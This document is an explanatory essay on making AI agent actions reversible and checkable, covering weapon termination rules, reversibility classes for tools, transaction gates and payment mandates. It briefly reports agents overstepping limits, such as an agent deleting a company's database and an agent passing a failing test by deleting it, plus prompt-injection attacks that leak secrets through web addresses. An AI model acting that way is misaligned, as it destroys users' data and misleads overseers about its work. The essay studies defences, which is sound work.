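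A weapon that chooses its own targets needs rules for breaking off an attack, in addition to a fuze standard for the munition. The main U.S. policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The directive does not apply to mines or to unguided munitions such as ordinary shells.

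Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must complete engagements within limits on time, area and other conditions that are consistent with the intentions of commanders and operators. A weapon that cannot do so must terminate the engagement or obtain further operator input before continuing. If it has also lost contact with its operator, it must terminate, because it cannot obtain that input. A weapon that loses contact but can stay within its limits may continue the engagement.

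Under the directive, operators of "operator-supervised" autonomous weapons must also be able to intervene and terminate engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", even after a weapon failure. This allows some damage before the operator intervenes. Operators of every system the directive covers need clear procedures for activating and deactivating the system's functions. The department's ethical principles for AI also call for the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways.

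Senior officials normally review a new autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding, although some supervised defensive systems are exempt. In the first review, they check that the design follows the termination rule. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need. The termination rule still applies after a waiver, but there could be no senior official checking whether the weapon complies.

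Terminating an engagement is also different from disarming a munition. A defensive gun terminates an engagement by ceasing fire, but a drone that breaks off an attack still carries its warhead. If the fuze has armed, it must return to a safe state before the drone lands near people.

The directive's future is uncertain. As of March 2026, its latest version dated from January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. A week later Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary about the risks of a rapid update, asking how the Pentagon would reduce them if a revision sped up fielding, compressed testing or limited human judgement over the use of force. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's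 plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) quotes the letter's list of existing safeguards, one of which is that weapons "allow for termination". The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026. If the Pentagon has issued a new version, the rules on termination may differ from those above.

### What does a way back cost?

A disarm command can fail to arrive or to work. Suppose it needs a control station, a radio link and a receiver in the munition, and each works 99 times in 100. If their failures are independent, the command succeeds 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99, or about 97%, of the time. The 3% failure rate is about 30,000 times the one-in-a-million limit on unintended arming in storage. Commanded disarm therefore cannot replace the safety features that prevent arming. It is still useful as a further layer, but only if somebody notices in time that the munition should not be armed.

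Making a fuze fail safe can make it harder to disarm. FMV says a failure should leave the fuze in a safe state, but notes that this requirement can degrade deactivation and self-destruction. This is probably because both need working parts and often power, which a fuze may lose if it shuts down after a fault. The fuze may then be unable to fire, destroy itself or indicate its condition, so a disposal team has to treat it as live.

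An enemy can also attack the link. The U.S. Department of Defense counts jamming, spoofing and ordinary loss of communications among the possible causes of weapon failure. Designers must therefore decide what a munition does when it loses contact. If it stays armed, an enemy can jam the link to stop its owners from disarming it, but if it becomes safe, the enemy can disable a whole field of munitions from a distance. Encryption makes forged commands harder to send but doesn't prevent jamming.

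People with legitimate access can misuse the command as well. Where several operators can fire a weapon, FMV requires that each of them be able to make it safe independently. Nobody has to find a colleague before stopping a dangerous weapon, but one careless or disloyal operator can disable it. This trade-off usually makes sense because a wrongly disarmed weapon tends to do less harm than a wrongly armed one, but it looks worse for a weapon defending a ship from an incoming missile. If the channel can also re-arm the munition, as in an off/on/off design, misuse is even more dangerous, and it would be odd to let one person re-arm it as easily as disarm it.

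Most companies have an easier choice about how to treat silence. If the service that approves payments goes offline, the €40,000 invoice can wait a few days with little harm, so the payment system can treat silence as a refusal. Spider suggests a different risk, which is that staff would soon look for a way around the check if false alarms stopped half of all genuine payments.

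## Which agent actions can be undone?

A company that lets an agent delete files may not know whether anyone could recover them. In *Can You Undo It?* (2026), Waghmare and Sufi propose labelling every tool by how well people can recover from its use, so that a gate can let recoverable actions through and hold back the rest. They give three conditions for exact restoration: a complete record of the earlier state, the authority to write it back, and no outsider who has seen or used the result. The file, the email and the transfer met these conditions to different degrees.

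The condition about authority is strict, because the person or program whose powers the agent is using must already be able to restore the state without anyone else's help. Railway's staff could restore PocketOS's database but Crane could not, so the deletion would have failed the test even though the data came back. An action that fails the test can still be recoverable to some degree, and the scheme has five classes:

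| Class | What recovery takes | Default policy | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing outside changed | Act | Read a database |
| R1, restorable | All three conditions hold | Act, then notify | Save a version in Git |
| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a limited cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget | Create a database table |
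| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | Close a browser tab |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall or compensate for the effect | Never act alone | Run an arbitrary database write |

R3 also includes changes to access rights, passwords, availability and physical state. A tool call takes the class of its worst effect, and a call the classifier does not recognise gets R4. The details of a call can lower its class only if they match a narrowly defined safe form. A database query does not qualify just because it begins with SELECT, the command for reading, since it can also call functions that write data.

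An operator can also lower a call to R1 by saving the old state first. The system must confirm that it has the copy before the call runs; otherwise the call keeps its original class. Saving the state afterwards is often impossible. *CoAgent* (2026), which describes a way for several agents to work on the same systems, gives the example of a command that deletes a database along with the information needed to rebuild it. Saving a copy cannot lower the class of a payment or a disclosure.

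In the €40,000 invoice example, reading the email is R0. Changing the account number in the supplier register is R1 if the company saved the old number, but only until a colleague pays another invoice from the register. Making the payment is R3 at best, because the company needs the bank's help to recover the money. Sending the confirmation email is R4.

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) would classify the email differently. It sorts actions into four classes: those that change nothing, and those that are reversible, compensable or irreversible. It counts a sent email as compensable because the sender can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi put any intended delivery of content to outsiders in R4, even if the sender can delete the stored message. R4 suits the invoice better, since a fraudster who learned from it that the new account is in use would still know that after a correction.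 Zhai and colleagues usefully conclude from their scheme that agents should be made more correctable by changing their tools, because a better model still cannot unsend an email.

### Labels on real tools

Many tools already carry simpler labels. Agents often reach tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard in which a program called a server offers an agent a set of tools. A post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog explains the four yes-or-no hints that a server can attach to each tool:

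- **Read-only:** the tool changes nothing.
- **Destructive:** its changes remove or overwrite things instead of only adding them.
- **Idempotent:** repeating the same call is safe.
- **Open-world:** the tool deals with outside parties or systems.

If a server omits the hints, each of the four defaults to the worst case. But the server's developer writes the hints and nothing enforces them, so a tool marked read-only could still delete files. The standard therefore tells client programs to distrust hints unless they come from a trusted server. The Model Context Protocol post advises developers to base safety guarantees on controls such as sandboxes, which restrict what a program can access.

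None of the four hints indicates whether anyone can undo the action. Sending an email, for example, is irreversible, but it isn't destructive in this sense because it only adds a message.

Waghmare and Sufi built a registry that sorts 536 tools on 20 MCP servers into five classes of their own, R0 to R4. They put 62.1% of the tools in R0, 5.8% in R1, 3.4% in R2, 7.3% in R3 and 21.5% in R4. Among the 203 tools that change something, 57% are in R4. These are shares of tools, not of the actions agents take, and Waghmare and Sufi labeled each tool by the broadest effect it can have.

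They then translated the MCP hints into their classes for the 481 tools where they could compare the two. The results differed for 118 tools, with the hints giving a more cautious class for 85 and a less cautious one for 33. Ten tools listed as irreversible in the registry had hints that translated to "no effect". No combination of hints can produce R2, because none of them can indicate that a further action would make up for the first.

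The registry's labels are drafts that AI helped to write and audit. Sufi reviewed 150 tools and rated 148. Only 75 of his ratings matched the registry, while 67 were more cautious and six were less cautious. A mismatch does not show which label is wrong. The review was also not an independent check, because Sufi is a co-author and approved 139 of the ratings in batches after an AI had proposed them.

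The 51% match rate is also a poor estimate for the whole registry, because the sample deliberately included many tools from the small middle classes. Weighting each class by its share of the registry would raise the rate to about 74%. Most of the disagreement is in those middle classes. Sufi's ratings matched for 28 of 34 tools in R0 and 30 of 34 in R4, but only one of 31 in R1. This is a serious problem for the scheme because R1 is the only class in which an agent may change something without asking.

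### Undoing the agent's work without a colleague's

Restoring even a perfect copy of an earlier state can erase good work done since. Suppose the system saves a copy of a report at 9:00, an agent wrongly rewrites the first paragraph at 9:05, and a colleague improves the third paragraph at 9:30. At 10:00 somebody notices the agent's mistake and restores the 9:00 copy, which also erases the colleague's work. A check that the file matches the saved copy would still pass.

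Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways of undoing an agent's edit on four small text files. Restoring the copy saved before the agent's edit erased a colleague's later work every time. The second method restored the copy only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit. This protected the colleague's work but left the agent's mistake in place. The third method, a three-way merge, compares the saved copy with the agent's version to find what the agent changed, and removes only those changes from the current file. It worked whenever the two edits were in separate paragraphs. When both edits changed the same line, a person had to decide.

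The same problem appeared in databases. If an agent creates a table and a colleague adds a row to it, deleting the table returns the database to exactly its original state but destroys the colleague's row. The result was worse in Git when a colleague had saved a version after the agent's. The usual command for undoing the latest saved version removed the colleague's version from the history and left the agent's in place, although the colleague's file survived on disk.

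Git also produced an exception to one of the registry's R1 labels. Undoing a save normally restored everything the researchers measured, but if the user was partway through merging two lines of work, Git lost the record of the merge. Reopening a closed browser tab recovered unsaved text from a plain text box in the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox, but not Safari. None of the three recovered unsaved text from a rich-text editor.

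These were small tests on artificial files, with one writer acting after another. Simultaneous edits would be harder to handle. The tests do show that whether files can be restored depends on when somebody tries and who has worked on them since. At PocketOS, Crane spent a day rebuilding bookings by hand before Railway recovered the old data. Copying the old data over the new could have erased that day's work.

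### Would the classes stop an attack?

Waghmare and Sufi also applied their rules to 2,158 recorded agent runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection attacks, and τ²-bench, in which agents serve simulated customers. For each tool call, they worked out whether a rule would have stopped the agent to ask a person. Of the 949 runs with an attack, 47 achieved the attacker's goal, and the researchers could identify the responsible action in 29 of those.

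| Rule | Attack actions stopped, of 29 | Approval requests in 1,209 harmless runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ask before high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask before any action that changes data | 18 | 1,895 |
| Reversibility classes with session guard | 29 | 1,904 |
| The same, but treating web visits as ordinary reading | 18 | 1,891 |

Once the agent has read any data, the session guard assigns R4 to every call that could send data out, unless the operator has approved the destination. Visiting a web page counts as such a call, because an agent can leak a secret by putting it in the address it requests.

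The guard stopped the 11 extra attack actions only because of that treatment of web visits. Without it, the classes stopped as many attack actions as the simple rule and saved only four approval requests in 1,209 runs. The guard's advantage therefore came from tracking what the agent had read, and the five classes added almost nothing on this data. They might add more in a workplace where agents mostly edit files with saved versions.

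The runs also came from a single older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and nobody knows how they would have continued after a refusal. Either rule would also produce so many requests that people might stop reading them. Under the guard, only 119 of the 770 harmless runs that had originally succeeded would have finished without interrupting anyone.

### Do the steps that change data cause most failures?

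The simple rule has some independent support. Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SABER*, asked whether an agent's failures come mostly from steps that change data, such as cancelling a booking, or from steps that only gather information. They used τ-Bench, an earlier version of the customer-service benchmark. For each run, they counted both kinds of step and compared the counts with those of a successful reference run. They then used logistic regression to estimate how much each extra or missing step reduced the odds of success:

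| Model | Domain | Per mismatch in data-changing steps | Per mismatch in other steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | Retail | −65% | −1% |
| GPT-5 | Airline | −87% | −4% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | Retail | −55% | −2% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | Airline | −91% | −11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Retail | −92% | −9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Airline | −96% | −19% |

Cutting the odds of success (not the probability) by 96% would lower a run's chance of success from 50% to about 4%. Steps that change data made up 14–18% of all steps, so checking just those would leave most of an agent's work uninterrupted.

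However, the result partly reflects how τ-Bench judges a run, which is largely by whether the final database matches the expected one. An extra search can't cause a mismatch the way an extra cancellation can. Counting steps also misses errors in their content, such as paying the €40,000 invoice once but to a fraudster. An unrelated benchmark for coding agents, also called *SABER* (2026), avoids this weakness by checking both the agent's actions and the final state of the workspace.

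Cuadron and colleagues also built a safeguard. Before each step that changes data, it reminds the agent of the rules, and a second model describes the step in plain language and asks a simulated user to confirm it. The safeguard also trims old material from the conversation. On a corrected version of τ-Bench, it raised Qwen3-Thinking's success rate from 58.5% to 78.2% on airline tasks and from 66.9% to 77.7% on retail tasks. In a separate test on airline tasks, reminders alone and confirmations alone each added about 10 percentage points. Stronger models gained less, and Claude Sonnet 4's success rate on retail tasks fell from 82.3% to 81.0%.

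Interrupting an agent that was about to succeed can make it fail. *The Intervention Paradox* (2026) reports that interventions lowered success rates by up to 26 percentage points on tasks that agents usually completed, but raised them by 2.8 points on a benchmark where agents usually failed.

### Can an agent learn what it cannot undo?

Somebody has to write and maintain declared labels. Before language-model agents became common, researchers tried to avoid this work in reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error to collect rewards. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) wanted an agent to avoid needless damage without a list of everything it must not break. They defined the reachability of state y from state x as the best expected value of γ^N that any behaviour can achieve, where N is the number of steps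 from x to y and γ is a number no greater than 1. If γ is 0.9, the reachability of an earlier state is 0.81 when the agent can always return to it in two steps, and 0 when it can never return.

A designer could penalise the agent by 1 minus the reachability of its starting state, but this has two problems. The agent may try to stop changes that people want. In one of the test environments, it takes sushi off a conveyor belt because a customer eating it would be irreversible. The penalty also reaches its maximum after one irreversible action, so the agent gets the same penalty for breaking a hundred vases as for breaking one.

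Krakovna and colleagues addressed the first problem by comparing the current state with the one that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing at its last step. For the second, they used relative reachability, which averages the loss of reachability over all possible states. For example, a world of two vases, each intact or broken, has four possible states. With γ set to 1, breaking one vase puts two states out of reach, for a penalty of 0.5, and breaking both puts three out of reach, for a penalty of 0.75.

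Calculating reachability exactly is impractical in a complicated world. Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, estimated reversibility from experience instead. They defined an action's degree of reversibility as the highest probability, under any behaviour, of returning to the state before the action. To approximate this, they trained a neural network to predict which of two observations came first. If intact vases always come before broken ones, breaking a vase is probably irreversible. If two states appear in either order about equally often, the agent can probably move between them.

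The method worked well in small simulations. One agent learned to cross a lawn by the stone path without stepping on the grass, which it would have spoiled. Another consistently solved a set of 1,000 levels of Sokoban, a puzzle where pushing a box into the wrong place can make a level unsolvable. But the lawn agent's estimates of what can be undone came from records of an agent acting at random, so some irreversible damage must happen before the network can learn to recognize it.

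The estimate also depends on what agents have tried. An accounts agent that has never requested a refund could conclude that every payment is irreversible. The estimate is also based only on the state the agent observes. If deleting an email from the "sent" folder makes the mailbox look as it did before, sending the email seems reversible, even if the recipient has read it.

Later work has stayed close to this approach. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) trained a classifier to detect when an agent was in an irreversible state, so that the agent could ask for an intervention. *Learning to Undo* (Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal, 2025) replaced the guesses about order with a running estimate of how often the agent returned to its earlier state within a set number of steps. It also let the agent go back one step when an action looked bad. In a simple game about walking along a cliff, this cut falls by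 more than 99.8%. Tests showed that the step back was the critical component, but a bank, unlike a simulator, cannot offer one after every action.

For now, declared labels work better for agents with real tools, because a company can inspect and correct a label before anything goes wrong. Some systems also have a partial safeguard against false labels. *L3M* (2026), a runtime for agents, uses a tool's declared list of effects, such as reading files, to calculate how far the tool's actions can be undone. A label may rate the actions as harder to undo than the calculation implies, but if it rates them as easier to undo, the system refuses to start. The safeguard still depends on the list of effects being correct.

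Blocking actions that are labelled hard to reverse can lower an agent's task scores. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) scores the reversibility of actions from 0 to 1, using handwritten declarations of how to reverse each tool's effects. The least reversible step sets the score, and the system blocks anything below 0.80. In tests with six models in three customer-service domains, it improved average task scores in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and domain. Compared with a critic that used a language model's judgement, it did better on airline tasks with all six models but worse in ten of the other 12 combinations. Retail scores fell sharply for the two strongest models, perhaps because many customers had asked for the kind of action that it blocks. Task scores do not measure how much harm the system prevented.

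### Reversible actions can still do serious harm

Waghmare and Sufi do not offer their classes as a replacement for judging severity. If an agent switches off a hospital's alarm system and fully restores it a minute later, a patient may have needed it during that minute. Recoverability alone could put this action in R1, but the scheme puts it in R3 because of its special rule about availability. That rule is sensible, but it brings a judgement of severity into a scale meant to measure recoverability.

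Relative reachability has a similar limitation. In the simplified vase world, the penalty is 0.5 for breaking one vase, however many vases there are, and almost 1 for breaking a hundred, so breaking more vases never more than doubles it. The penalty also doesn't depend on how valuable the vases are.

Severity alone is not enough either, since the high-severity rule in the replay missed 20 of the 29 attack actions. A gate should consider severity, reversibility and roughly how soon people would notice a mistake. Most accounts departments would want an agent to ask permission before changing a supplier's bank details, but not before sending the supplier a thank-you email. A gate based only on reversibility would require permission for the email, which can't be unsent, but would let the agent change the bank details and report it afterwards if the company had saved the old ones.

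## How can an action be checked before it takes effect?

A gate that examines one tool call at a time can miss harm caused by several calls together. In the invoice example, changing a supplier's details and paying a supplier are both routine, but doing both because of one unverified email is dangerous. Databases can treat several changes as a single unit, called a transaction, and several research groups adapted this idea to AI agents in 2026.

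Suppose a bank moves €100 from one customer's account to another's. Its database has to subtract €100 from one balance and add it to the other, and a crash between the two steps would make the money disappear. In a transaction, the database prepares both changes and then commits them by writing a single record in its log. After a crash, it completes both changes if the log contains that record and discards both if it doesn't. Other users normally see neither change before the commit.

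### Two-phase commit

If the changes are in separate databases, one log entry is no longer enough. Two-phase commit adds a coordinator, a program that gets all the databases to make the same decision. Suppose a company keeps its supplier register in one database and its payment ledger in another:

1. The coordinator asks both databases to prepare. Each one makes its change provisionally, locks the affected records, and saves enough information to finish or undo the change even after a crash.
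2. Each database votes yes or no. A yes is a promise that it can still commit later, whatever happens in the meantime.
3. If both vote yes, the coordinator writes "commit" in its own log, which is the commit point for the whole transaction. If either votes no or fails to answer in time, the coordinator decides to abort.
4. The coordinator announces the decision. Both databases then make their changes final or discard them, and release the locks.

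Suppose the register votes yes and the coordinator crashes before announcing a decision. The register cannot safely commit, because the ledger may have voted no, or safely abort, because the coordinator may have sent the ledger a commit decision just before the crash. The register can query the ledger, but if the ledger has also voted yes and received no decision, both must keep their records locked until the coordinator recovers or an administrator intervenes. Large systems reduce this risk by running the coordinator on several machines.

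A fuze stays unarmed if it does not sense the next launch condition. A database in two-phase commit can similarly abort if it receives no message, but only before it votes yes.

### Checking a whole task at once

An agent's changes can be consistent with one another and still be wrong. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) therefore defines a transaction as a bounded series of agent steps that commits only if it meets the task's conditions and preserves certain rules about what the data mean.

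*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that investigates an outage. The agent reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them, and prepares a Slack message for the engineers on call. Each step is reasonable, but the message may reveal something derived from the secret.

Their system, Cordon, sits between the agent and its tools. It applies file changes to a private copy called shadow state, which the agent can see but others cannot. It puts messages and other external effects in an outbox instead of sending them. It also records which earlier results each action depended on, so it can trace the Slack message back to the key even if the summary has reworded everything. Cordon then checks the whole task under this rule:

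commit(T) ⇒ valid(T, Cₜ) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D)

The arrow means that the commit may happen only if everything on the right is true, and ∧ means "and". The other symbols are:

- T is the transaction, which contains all the work on one task.
- Cₜ is the set of constraints at time t. It has three parts: the user's current intent (Iₜ), the authority the agent has received (Aₜ) and the system's policy (Pₜ).
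- E is the set of external effects, such as emails and payments. They are staged if they are all still in the outbox.
- W and D are the local writes and deletes. They are recoverable if Cordon can still restore the earlier state.

The small t matters because intent, authority and policy can change while the agent works. If a manager requests a payment in the morning but cancels it before the commit, the transaction is no longer valid.

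Cordon does not let untrusted input justify a sensitive local change unless the transaction passes validation under the current constraints. In the fraudulent invoice example, the new account number came from an unverified email, so Cordon could block the change even if the agent has permission to edit the register. This requires someone to have already classed incoming email as untrusted and the register as sensitive.

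Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows that each led to a harmful action, such as a hidden change to security settings or a mass deletion. Without protection, the agent, which ran on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, committed the harmful action in all 45. Cordon stopped all 45, while existing kinds of defence, such as sandboxes and filters on outgoing text, stopped 14 before the commit, detected five afterwards and missed 26.

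The comparison probably overstates Cordon's advantage, because the researchers built the workflows around the kind of harm Cordon is designed to catch. The figure of 14 also combines results from nine kinds of defence, each tried separately on five workflows, whereas a company could use several together.

The mean time per workflow rose from 25.6 seconds without Cordon to 31.4 seconds when the approver accepted every risky action. It fell to 23.6 seconds when the approver rejected them, because those runs ended early. These figures include the wait for approval. Judging by the timings, that wait was only 12 or 13 seconds per workflow when the approver accepted every risky action. An approver who has to phone a supplier before deciding will take much longer. On two ordinary benchmarks, Cordon did not measurably reduce the agent's success rate.

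### Waiting for earlier work to finish

A valid action can still go wrong if somebody else is working on the same records. One agent might read an order, then change its delivery address while another agent cancels the order. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by controlling when each transaction may commit.

Atomix gives each piece of work a number, called an epoch, that sets its place in line. Each resource, such as an order or a file, has a frontier that shows how far along the line all earlier work on it has finished. A transaction T may commit only when:

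frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every r in R(T)

Here R(T) is the set of resources that T has read or may change, and e(T) is the highest epoch number among its reads and effects. Suppose a payment has epoch 7 and depends on a supplier's entry in the register. The payment must wait until every lower-numbered transaction that touches this entry has committed or aborted. Atomix then checks whether anything the payment relied on has changed since the agent read it. If so, Atomix aborts the transaction and retries with the new data.

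Atomix holds back emails and transfers until the transaction commits, and meanwhile replies to the agent that the request is queued. It runs reversible actions immediately and cancels them if the transaction aborts. If an agent books a hotel room, for example, the hotel receives a real booking before the commit and may turn away another guest, even if Atomix later cancels the booking.

The researchers tested recovery on 30 retail customer-service tasks using GPT-4.1, with a 30% chance of a fault at each tool call. Atomix completed 57% of the tasks cleanly, close to the 60% it achieved on ten tasks without faults. An agent without transactions completed none. Returning to a saved checkpoint and replaying the work did about as well as Atomix, at 53%, but it performed much worse when the work included emails. In another test, each method faced 500 emails that it should have held back because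 their transactions were going to fail:

| Method | Emails wrongly sent, of 500 |
| --- | --- |
| No transactions | 500 |
| Send, then try to compensate | 400 |
| Return to a checkpoint and replay | 200 |
| Atomix, with email labelled incorrectly | 300 |
| Atomix, with email labelled correctly | 0 |

Every method also delivered all 500 legitimate emails. Two older methods matched Atomix's zero, but one needed about 30 lines of code per tool and the other about 50, compared with 17 for Atomix.

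The result for incorrect labels is a serious concern because Sufi often disagreed with the reversibility registry's labels. Misdeclaring which records a tool touches also causes harm. When the researchers declared too few records, Atomix allowed conflicting changes in 66 of 200 trials. Declaring too many caused no violations, though it can make agents wait unnecessarily.

Atomix itself adds only about 8 microseconds of delay per step, but a stuck agent can still hold up every agent behind it on the same record until a timeout. Atomix also does not check whether an action makes sense. In one test it committed all 22 invalid actions, and it stopped them only after the researchers added a separate check of the actions' content.

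### Treating model output as a proposal

Databases traditionally trust the program that submits a transaction to know what it wants. Chang and Geng (2026), in *Mnemosyne*, argue that a language model does not deserve this trust. Under their approach, Agentic Transaction Processing, everything a model produces is only a proposal. A deterministic program, which always gives the same answer for the same input, decides whether to admit it:

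1. It reads the proposal, checks whether it repeats an earlier one, and identifies the records over which it could conflict with others.
2. It looks up the current state in a log of committed changes, ignoring rejected proposals and changes that later ones have reversed.
3. It applies a set of written rules, C, for example that a plan must not rely on outdated facts.
4. If two proposals conflict, it handles them one at a time or rejects one.
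5. It adds the admitted change to the log, or records why it rejected the proposal.

The system must log a change before it allows any external effects. In Chang and Geng's example, a model reorganises a family's Thanksgiving after a flight delay. The new schedule is correctly formatted, but it uses the afternoon driving time for a rush-hour trip and omits the grandmother's pickup without warning. A program with the travel times and the family's existing commitments can reject both errors without being good at planning.

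An agent told to fix a failing software test can make the failure disappear by deleting the test. Under another rule, the program rejects such a repair unless it can confirm that the problem is solved or that the evidence remains available.

Chang and Geng tested their checks in Temporal, a widely used system for running multi-step processes, on only four cases, one valid and three flawed. Temporal's ordinary checks admitted all four, but only the valid one passed when Chang and Geng added their own. They also collected 80 proposals from Claude, GPT and two versions of DeepSeek, and no invalid proposal was committed. In the 40 cases where something went wrong partway through a task, their program admitted 24 proposals and rejected 16. In a separate test with up to 10,000 operations on a local database, the checks reduced throughput by 5.2–6.6%.

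The zero mostly shows that the program enforces C correctly, because "invalid" mostly means "against the rules in C". Chang and Geng acknowledge that their main safety tests are best read as evidence that the gate works and that nothing bypassed it on the hazards they tried. Writing rules that cover the real dangers is the difficult part. For example, a rule that only checks the format of an account number would accept a fraudster's account.

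In April 2026, attackers hijacked more than 20,000 Instagram accounts through Meta's AI-assisted account recovery. According to the technology publisher O'Reilly, the system sent them password reset links because a later authorisation step failed to verify the email addresses they supplied. Making the process a transaction would not have helped without a rule requiring that check.

### Holds and mandates

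Card payments already have something like a prepare step. When a guest checks into a hotel, the hotel asks the card issuer to authorise an amount, and the issuer sets that amount aside from the guest's balance or credit limit. The hotel later captures the payment, meaning it claims what the guest actually owes. If the guest cancels, the hotel can release the hold. An authorisation resembles a yes vote in two-phase commit, but it expires, so a crash at the hotel does not lock up the guest's money indefinitely. The hotel also receives the approval, and the guest usually sees a pending transaction.

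An authorisation does not show whether the cardholder wanted an agent to make a particular purchase. Current payment systems assume that a person clicks "buy" on a trusted site, according to the website of the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2). Google designed AP2 to replace that click with signed records called mandates. More than 60 firms backed its launch, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*.

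AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* uses a Checkout Mandate, which proves to the merchant that the agent may make the purchase, and a Payment Mandate, which proves to the companies handling the payment that the agent may pay for it. The merchant first signs a description of the purchase, and both mandates include a hash of it, a short code that changes if anyone alters the description. An agent therefore cannot use approval for one purchase to make a different one.

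If the user is present, they approve the exact purchase on a screen that no language model controls. If not, they sign "open" mandates in advance, and these mandates set limits such as a maximum price. The agent later signs "closed" mandates for a specific purchase, and ordinary code at the merchant and the payment companies checks that the purchase stays within the limits. The protocol recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows.

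After using an open mandate, the agent must not present another unless it receives a rejection. This rule is meant to stop it from making several purchases with one approval. However, the rule depends on the agent to comply, and the protocol elsewhere treats the agent as a potential attacker, so payment companies would be wise to keep their own record of used mandates.

Mandates would not necessarily stop the fraudulent invoice either. A fraudster posing as a merchant can sign a purchase description, and if the company's open mandate limits only the amount, the payment would still go through. A mandate that specifies the supplier's known account would block it.

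The protocol was also at an early stage in 2026. Lumar's *AP2*, a software vendor's guide, reports that the FIDO Alliance, an industry group for login standards, received it in April and that adoption was still limited to early pilots in July. Andrew Shikiar, who leads the alliance, argued in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that the industry still needed open standards for proving that a person had authorised an agent. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that the card standards body EMVCo was developing its own way to show payment companies what a consumer had authorised.

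### The €40,000 invoice in four stages

Companies pay many large invoices by bank transfer, which normally has no separate capture step. The company can still reserve the money in its own ledger, or schedule a transfer that it can cancel until the bank sends it. The agent's work could then go through these stages:

| Stage | What happens | What others can see | How to abort |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
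| Draft | The agent enters the new account number in a private copy of the register | Nothing; colleagues still see the old number | Discard the draft |
| Validate | The system checks the change against company policy and evidence from outside the email | Possibly an enquiry, if staff contact the supplier or the bank | Discard the draft |
| Hold | The company reserves €40,000 or schedules the transfer | The bank sees a scheduled transfer; the payee normally sees nothing | Cancel the transfer, release the money and discard the draft |
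| Release | The system saves the new number, sends the payment and then emails the supplier | The payee sees the money and the email | Too late to abort |

The change is only a draft, so if a colleague pays another of the supplier's invoices in the meantime, the money still goes to the old account. The email goes last because a missing confirmation is a minor nuisance, while confirming a payment that then fails would mislead the supplier.

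Making every step before the release reversible may not protect the company if validation relies on the fraudulent email. For example, if staff call the phone number printed on the invoice, the fraudster may answer.

### Services that cannot prepare

Two-phase commit needs every participant to prepare and vote, but Mohammadi and colleagues point out that ordinary web services and email servers do not offer this. Designers instead hold the request in an outbox on their own side. This keeps the action reversible for longer, but it does not guarantee that the outside service will accept the request. For example, a bank may reject a transfer when it is released, after a company has already saved the new account number.

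The problem is worse if a transaction contains two irreversible actions, because the first may succeed and the second fail. Atomix retries a limited number of times, then stops and records which actions went out and which did not. Mohammadi and colleagues concede that software running above the tools cannot solve this problem. To solve it, the outside services would have to add a way to prepare an action before committing it.

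If the connection drops after the company submits the €40,000 payment, the company cannot tell whether the bank paid or never received the request, and trying again could pay twice. The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a unique code sent with the request so that the bank can recognise a repeat and ignore it. If the bank does not support such keys, it is safer to check whether the payment went through before retrying. After a crash, Cordon resends a message that may already have gone out only if it has evidence that the first attempt failed. Otherwise it leaves the case for review, so somebody may have to wait for an answer.

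These systems also control only the actions that pass through them. An outbox for approved tools would not have held the PocketOS agent's deletion request, which went straight to the hosting provider. Cordon blocks network access for commands by default, which might have stopped the request.

### Dry runs

A dry run, such as Terraform's preview, shows what an action would do without doing it. A dry run can be wrong because some code runs only during the real action, some values do not exist until then, and an outside service may respond differently to a test. If an agent that uses a language model rehearses a task and then starts again, it may also choose different steps the second time.

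A good solution is to commit the result of a trial run instead of running the action again. Cordon runs a command on a copy of the files, checks what changed, and moves those changes into the real workspace if they pass. In one test, a routine cleanup command that looked harmless would have deleted a large number of files, but Cordon could count the deletions in the copy and discard them. Similarly, Terraform can save a plan and later apply exactly that plan, but will not apply it if Terraform's record of the system has changed in the meantime.

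The copy still differs from the real workspace. A command that needs the internet may fail in Cordon's sandbox, and Cordon's snapshots omit some folders that change often, including the one where Git stores its history. Payments are harder to rehearse because a test can show that the bank would accept the format of a transfer, but not who controls the receiving account.

### When facts change after the check

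Suppose the €40,000 payment passes validation at 10:00. At 10:05 the real supplier calls to report that someone has hacked its email, and a colleague marks the supplier as frozen in the register. At 10:10 the system releases the payment, relying on the 10:00 check.

One remedy is to lock the supplier's entry from the check until the commit. Here, that would do harm by stopping the colleague from freezing the supplier. Locks also make people and programs wait. In Mohammadi and colleagues' simulations, a single lock for everything made 64 agents wait an average of 2.4 seconds per task, even though they worked on unrelated records. A lock held while a manager considers an approval could block work for hours.

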